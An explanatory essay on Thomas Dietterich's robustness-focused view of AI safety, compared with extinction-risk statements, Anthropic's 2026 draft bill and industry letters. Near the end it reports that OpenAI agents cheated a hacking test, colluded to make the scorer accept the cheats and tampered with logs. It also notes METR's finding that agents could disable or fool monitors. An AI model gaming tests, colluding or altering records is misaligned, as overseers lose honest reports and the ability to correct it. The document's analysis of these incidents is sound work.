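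In October 2026 Politico obtained a draft federal bill that Anthropic had shown to lawmakers. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage or killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The bill would override some state laws, and labs could pay their own evaluators as long as the fee did not depend on the result. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) judged it much weaker than a rival bill in Congress and thought it read like "business interests winning out". *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a reply from Anthropic's head of federal affairs, who said the draft put published ideas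 into legal language for a few offices and left out some of what the company wanted. Anthropic then promised to revise the bill, according to Stanciuc's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026).

If the draft was self-serving, it was self-serving in Das's sense. A high threshold for government action and fewer state laws would help Anthropic, but they would also help many newcomers. The dispute over open-weight models is a better example of a possible barrier. Anyone can download and run these models, and they compete with the leaders' paid services. Willison (2026) noted that Anthropic did not sign a letter supporting open models that other companies published in July 2026. Anthropic said that it had never advocated a ban on them, but it wanted a crackdown on "industrial-scale distillation", the training of one model on another's output.

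Lobbying totals are limited evidence of who gained from the statements. OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, 61% more than a year earlier, according to POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026). One campaigner quoted there says that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation", but Anthropic's $40 million went to the side supporting regulation.

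### The staff letter of July 2026

*Pacing the Frontier*, published on 28 July 2026, is the hardest case for the capture argument. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed it, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They asked the US government to back international work on the technology and institutions the world would need to "deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI development, but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet. A rough count in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* put the signers at 9.8% of Anthropic's staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google's AI staff. Both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter, and Altman said OpenAI had helped shape its wording, according to *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety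 slowdown* (Axios, 2026).

A suspicious reader could say that if all the frontier labs slow down together, whoever is ahead stays ahead. The signers instead described a prisoner's dilemma, in which every lab might prefer that all of them slow down, but a lab that slows down alone loses ground to the rest. A sincere lab in that position would ask the government for rules, but so would a lab that wanted to shut out competitors. We can tell which kind of lab is asking by whether the rules would bind the leaders first, who would check compliance, and whether a small company could afford to comply.

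People outside the companies have made similar demands. *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026) called on the labs to agree immediately on a pacing framework that third parties could verify. The signers were the lead sponsors of safety laws in New York, Illinois and California. Groups affiliated with Anthropic had spent $10 million supporting one of them, Alex Bores, as a candidate before he lost. But when the company's draft bill came out in October, Hashim linked to a post by Bores as an example of the criticism.

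## What he wanted done instead: security, reliability and applied regulation

Dietterich and eighteen other past, current and incoming presidents of AAAI set out their own priorities in a public letter. AAAI lists Francesca Rossi, its president from 2022 to 2024, as the first signatory, so the letter comes from the same period as the two statements. The presidents were concerned that AI systems might make errors, give biased recommendations, threaten privacy, affect jobs and "empower bad actors with new tools". They mentioned neither a pause nor extinction. Their requests were practical:

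- Governments should give scientists enough resources to study large-scale models, support research on AI's wider influence, encourage good practice in risk assessment, "insightfully regulate applications" and thwart criminal uses.
- Technology companies should give university researchers access to their models and expertise, and share what they are doing about safety, reliability, fairness and equity.
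- AI researchers should expand their work on safety, reliability and ethics, study both short-term and longer-term effects, and make room for these subjects at their main conferences.

The AAAI presidents' letter was not a rebuttal of either statement. Bart Selman signed it and also appears on the Future of Life Institute's list for the pause letter, and Eric Horvitz signed both it and the extinction statement. The pause letter's signatories also wanted more reliable systems. The two letters differ most clearly over what governments should control. The pause letter would have stopped labs from training models above a certain power, whatever their intended use. The AAAI presidents wanted rules for particular uses, so that a medical regulator, for example, could apply standards it already has. As Dietterich pointed out in 2025, this is harder to do with a chatbot that people use for everything.

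Dietterich was willing to go beyond regulation and stop a technology, at least when he could identify a specific use and danger. In *Steps Toward Robust Artificial Intelligence* (2017), he wrote that nobody should deploy autonomous weapons until engineers could give strong guarantees for the combined system of human and robot. He thought a treaty banning offensive autonomous weapons "would be a safer course for humanity to follow".

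### Known and unknown unknowns

He explained most fully what he meant by reliable AI in the 2017 paper, which was based on his 2016 presidential address to AAAI. He wanted systems to withstand five things: operator mistakes, badly specified goals, cyberattacks, errors in their model of the world, and whatever that model leaves out. He addressed only the last two in the paper.

A system can represent a known unknown as uncertain, for example by giving it a probability, but its model leaves out unknown unknowns entirely. Dietterich's example was starting a car. Engineers can list many conditions, such as fuel and a charged battery, but a complete list would also have to include "There is no potato in the tail pipe." Modeling everything would not help either, because a more complex model needs more training data to reach the same accuracy.

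One of his methods for known unknowns changes what a planning system tries to achieve. Such a system normally looks for the strategy with the best average result. Dietterich pointed out that a conservation plan could have a good average even though the species dies out a quarter of the time. The alternative, conditional value at risk, works like this:

1. Simulate a strategy many times and record the total reward *V* of each run.
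2. Take the worst fraction *α* of the runs, for instance the worst 10%.
3. Average the rewards in that group, which gives E[*V* | *V* ≤ *q*], where *q* is the reward that marks off the worst 10%.
4. Search for the strategy that makes this average as high as possible.

In his illustration, the average of the worst tenth of outcomes rose from 3.06 to 3.94, but the system gave up many of its best outcomes. Other researchers had proved that the same strategy also protects against wrong probabilities. It is the best choice against an opponent who can change the odds of events, as long as no sequence of events becomes more than 1/*α* times as likely (ten times, when *α* is 10%).

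This method puts extra weight on disasters. A disaster with a 1% chance of happening makes up a tenth of the worst 10% of outcomes. Dietterich proposed the method for decisions by machines, not for choosing which risks researchers should study. But the same caution would favour studying extinction, even if its probability is low.

His main example of an unknown unknown came from his own laboratory. His group had trained a vision system to sort photographs of stream insects into 54 groups, so that biologists could monitor the health of rivers. Real samples also contain leaves, twigs and other creatures, and the system had to assign each of these to one of the 54 groups. The researchers tried rejecting images when the system's confidence was low. With the confidence threshold set so that the two error rates were equal, the system still wrongly rejected more than 20% of the known insects and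 wrongly accepted more than 20% of the unfamiliar objects.

The group then put an anomaly detector in front of the classifier. The detector scores each input by how unlike the training examples it is. If the score exceeds a threshold, the system refuses to answer; otherwise, it passes the input to the classifier. The researchers tested the detector on letters of the alphabet, with A and B as the familiar ones. To miss fewer than 5% of the new letters, it had to reject half of the familiar ones. Eight years later, in a Paris talk, *Integrating machine learning into safety-critical systems*, Dietterich (2025) reported major improvements from deep learning but warned that "No method can guarantee to detect all novelty".

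### Measuring robustness with damaged photographs

*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) gave researchers a common way to measure one kind of robustness. Hendrycks, then at the University of California, Berkeley, later directed the organization behind the extinction statement. The Future of Life Institute helped fund both this work and the 2017 paper.

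The two researchers took the test images from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, and damaged them in 15 ways, including blur, snow, fog and digital compression, at five levels of severity each. They told other researchers not to train networks on the damaged images, because the test was meant to show how well a network performs on kinds of damage that were not in its training data.

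Some kinds of damage are harder to see through than others, so they compared each network with AlexNet, an influential network from 2012. For one kind of damage, the corruption error is

CE = (*E*₁ + *E*₂ + *E*₃ + *E*₄ + *E*₅) ÷ (*A*₁ + *A*₂ + *A*₃ + *A*₄ + *A*₅)

where *E* is the network's error rate at each severity and *A* is AlexNet's. The mean over all 15 kinds is the network's overall score, and lower is better. A second measure, the relative corruption error, first subtracts each network's error rate on undamaged images, so it shows how much the damage itself adds.

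Suppose a newer network misclassifies 44, 52, 60, 68 and 76% of foggy images, and AlexNet misclassifies 55, 65, 75, 85 and 95%. The sums are 300 and 375, so the corruption error is 80%, and the newer network looks better. But if their error rates on clear images are 24% and 44%, fog adds 180 points to the newer network's total and only 155 to AlexNet's. The relative error is 116%, so fog hurts the newer network more.

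The real results had the same pattern for ResNet-50, a much more accurate successor to AlexNet:

| Network | Error on undamaged images (%) | Mean corruption error (%) | Relative error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.5 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| ResNet-50 | 23.9 | 76.7 | 105.0 |
| DenseNet-121 | 25.6 | 73.4 | 92.8 |
| ResNeXt-50 | 22.9 | 68.2 | 88.6 |
| ResNeXt-101 | 21.0 | 62.2 | 80.1 |

Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that robustness in itself had "barely changed" from AlexNet to ResNet. They wrote, "Thus our 'superhuman' classifiers are decidedly subhuman." But the ResNeXt networks did better on both measures, and the larger of the two did best, so some of the robustness Dietterich wanted came from building bigger models.

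Such tests can also be too harsh. *Specification Overfitting in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) quotes later critics who thought these benchmarks underestimate robustness in many applications, because they give the network no chance to adapt even when the same damage recurs. For example, a car that has driven through fog for an hour could adjust to it.

Dangerous machinery needs far lower error rates than today's vision systems achieve. Dietterich served on the committee that produced the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), which compared the best vision system's 97% accuracy on ImageNet with a common safety requirement of one error in a billion. The system's error rate is about thirty million times too high. In principle, six systems that each fail 3% of the time would all fail together less than once in a billion times, but only if their failures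 were independent. Extra cameras add little if the same fog blinds them all. The committee suggested adding sensors that work differently, such as radar, and having the vision system report when it is unsure.

The benchmark also measures average performance over many images, while safety engineers care about the worst cases. Dietterich made this distinction in *Making Machine Learning Safer in High-Stakes Settings* (Frueh, 2025). He called for an "outer loop" of people and software that detects new situations, collects data on them, and retrains and retests the system.

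### Organisations that expect to fail

That outer loop depends on the people who run the technology, and Dietterich (2018), in *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations*, looked to research on high-reliability organisations for advice about them. These organisations run hazardous technology with very few accidents because of how their people watch for and handle failure. Researchers had studied nuclear power plants, aircraft carriers and the electrical grid, partly in response to the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that catastrophic accidents are unavoidable in sufficiently complex systems. They found five habits:

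- Staff assume that there are ways to fail that nobody has seen yet. They study near misses, and treat a lack of failures as a sign that they are not looking hard enough.
- They distrust simple explanations, and bring in people with different training to argue about what happened.
- A small group always follows closely what the system is doing.
- Teams practise improvising together, so that they can handle surprises.
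- Anyone can raise an alarm and stop operations.

Dietterich drew three lessons for AI. The first was that people and AI systems should form a high-reliability organisation together, in which the AI also looks for anomalies and near misses. He later gave an example of a near miss that is easy to overlook, in which a car stays the required two metres from a pedestrian only because the pedestrian jumped out of the way. To recognise this as a near miss, the car has to work out what would have happened if the pedestrian had stood still.

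His second lesson, which concerned high-risk uses, was to "only deploy AI technology in organizations that maintain high reliability". Police in South Wales had used face recognition at 15 public events, where it correctly identified 234 people with outstanding warrants and raised 2,451 false alarms, so about 91% of its alarms were false. Dietterich thought careful staff could handle this by checking every alarm, but that an American officer with a body camera, facing someone who might be armed, could not. For high-risk uses, his rule is in one way stricter than the pause letter, since it has no time limit.

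The third lesson is harder to reconcile with his other views. He wanted AI to monitor the human team for overconfidence, complacency and hubris, and to have the power to halt operations when it found them. An AI with that power would need to understand very well what the team was trying to do. The proposal also seems inconsistent with his assurance in 2015 that people would not let AI run the world.

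### What he would build instead of chatbots

On 4 July 2023, within weeks of the extinction statement, Dietterich gave a talk in Valencia, which AIhub posted as *What’s wrong with LLMs and what we should be building instead* (Dietterich, 2023). LLMs are large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT. Dietterich had a commercial connection to the subject as chief scientist of BigML, a machine learning company. *What’s Wrong with LLMs (Large Language Models)* (atakancetinsoy, 2023), a post on the company's blog, summarised the talk and ended by offering readers a product demonstration.

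Dietterich's slides for a later version of the talk, *What's Wrong with Large Language Models* (2024), list many faults. The models contradict themselves, give dangerous answers, plan badly, cost too much to retrain, and cannot show which documents an answer came from. He traced these problems to one cause, which is that "Large Language Models are not knowledge bases" but statistical models of what a knowledge base would probably contain.

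He illustrated this with a table of four company heads, three in California and one in Oregon. Karen Lynch, who works in Rhode Island, is not in the table. If someone asks where she works, a database returns "unknown", but a statistical model answers California, with a probability of 75%.

He proposed instead to separate language from knowledge. A language model would read a text and record its facts in a knowledge graph, a store of linked statements such as which company owns a television station. To answer a question, the language model would look up the answer there and put it into words. Engineers could then correct a fact without retraining the model, and users could see each fact's source. Other modules would handle memory, planning, formal reasoning and checks on the system's own behaviour.

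Dietterich admitted that people disagree about what is true, that graphs capture general rules poorly, and that there were "many, many details to be worked out!!" Research in this direction still has supporters. The New Lines Institute (2026) recommended that the US National Science Foundation spend $80–100 million over five years on an institute for neuro-symbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit knowledge or rules. But Dietterich's criticism of the models' planning is now outdated, as OpenAI's agents showed in July 2026.

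For general audiences, Dietterich focused on harms people might meet in daily life. In *The Many Flavors of Artificial Intelligence & Understanding Large Language Models* (September 2025), he warned of phishing, faked kidnappings, invented legal briefs, insecure software, and students who never learn to build an argument. He also expected criminals and police to get autonomous drones like those in Ukraine, but he did not list extinction among the dangers. For protection he turned to an "AI Bill of Rights", with independent testing, safeguards against discrimination, limits on data collection, notice when an automated system is in use, and a human alternative when it fails. These rights protect people against whoever runs a system, so they fit the AAAI presidents' preference for regulating applications.

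### Would this catch a system with the wrong goal?

Much of the worry behind the extinction statement is about a capable system pursuing a goal its makers did not intend. Dietterich counted this as a failure of robustness. Badly specified goals, which he and Horvitz had called the "Sorcerer's Apprentice" problem, were second on his 2017 list. Two years later, in *What High-Reliability Human Organizations can Teach Us about Robust Artificial Intelligence*, he defined robust AI as AI that remains safe and successful despite, among other things, "Errors in the problem formulation".

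The habits of high-reliability organisations should help here too, since staff who expect unknown kinds of failure do not need to predict exactly how a goal will go wrong. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), which addresses extinction risk, cites Dietterich in arguing that AI developers can learn from institutions with good records in hazardous industries. NPR (2023) quoted Hendrycks, who has worked on both reliability and extinction risk, as saying that "Societies can manage multiple risks at once".

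But his 2017 paper set aside the problem of badly specified goals, and its methods don't solve it. A planner that guards against the worst outcomes will guard against the wrong ones if the reward is wrong. An anomaly detector looks for unusual inputs, so it may miss a system that pursues a bad goal in familiar surroundings. A capable system might also try to get past the detector, which fog does not do.

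OpenAI's agents did something close to this. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and the safety group Redwood Research investigated how the agents came to hack Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the agents found a universal way to cheat on a hacking test within four hours. They then worked together for days to make the scorer accept their cheats, and tried to tamper with logs.

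This undermines two things that Dietterich's programme relies on. Redundancy works when failures are independent, but agents in separate, supposedly isolated environments were cooperating. High-reliability organisations depend on honest reports of what went wrong, and these agents tried to alter the records. Human organisations can usually assume that their staff do not want an accident. *Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles* (2025), which applies high-reliability principles to AI agents, notes that organisations invest in shaping workers' motivation as well as in technology and knowledge. Getting an AI agent's motivation right is still an unsolved problem.

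The incident is much weaker evidence of extinction risk. The agents were trying to do well on a test. In its *June 2026 progress report*, published the month before the incident, METR had found that agents routinely deceived or overreached to complete hard tasks, but it knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which they took egregious actions to gain long-term power. Companies' monitoring systems caught many harmful actions, though agents could disable or fool those systems.

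METR's remedy was also close to what Dietterich had recommended in 2018. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wanted AI companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the causes of the worst ones, ideally with independent researchers. Dietterich's programme therefore seems necessary for this problem but not sufficient, because investigators can find out that a system had the wrong goal but still need a way to correct that in the next one.

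### How his view had moved by 2025

Dietterich's priorities changed little in the two years after the statements. In *Artificial Intelligence*, an Oberlin College interview recorded after GPT-5 came out, he discussed false answers, jobs, education, energy use and artists' rights. He thought the law should protect an artist's style as well as individual works. Extinction did not come up. He still thought one subject was crowding out others, but now it was large language models, which he said were "sucking all the oxygen out of the room".

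He told Oberlin's president that machine learning was "in a moment of crisis", because companies had scaled up the models enormously and "they still don't do what we want them to do". He meant that the models invented facts and failed to learn general rules. People who fear extinction would agree that the models don't do what we want, but they would worry about different failures, and would worry more as the models improved.

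His Paris talk in February 2025 shows a larger change. Traditional safety engineers begin by defining where and how a system will operate, then list the hazards and decide how much risk is acceptable, perhaps one death in 100 million hours for a truck on a motorway. On his last slide, Dietterich conceded that general-purpose AI has no such setting outside narrow applications, that the range of potential harms is very wide, and that the technology changes too often.

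He also described safety as a control problem, in which the controller includes the companies that run a system, the regulators and elected officials. He called this controller "Poorly-developed" for general-purpose AI, and listed competition between nations among the difficulties. In 2015 he had thought engineers could easily limit what an automated system does. By 2025 he doubted that the institutions were ready, and their lack of readiness had been one of the pause letter's main reasons for asking labs to stop.
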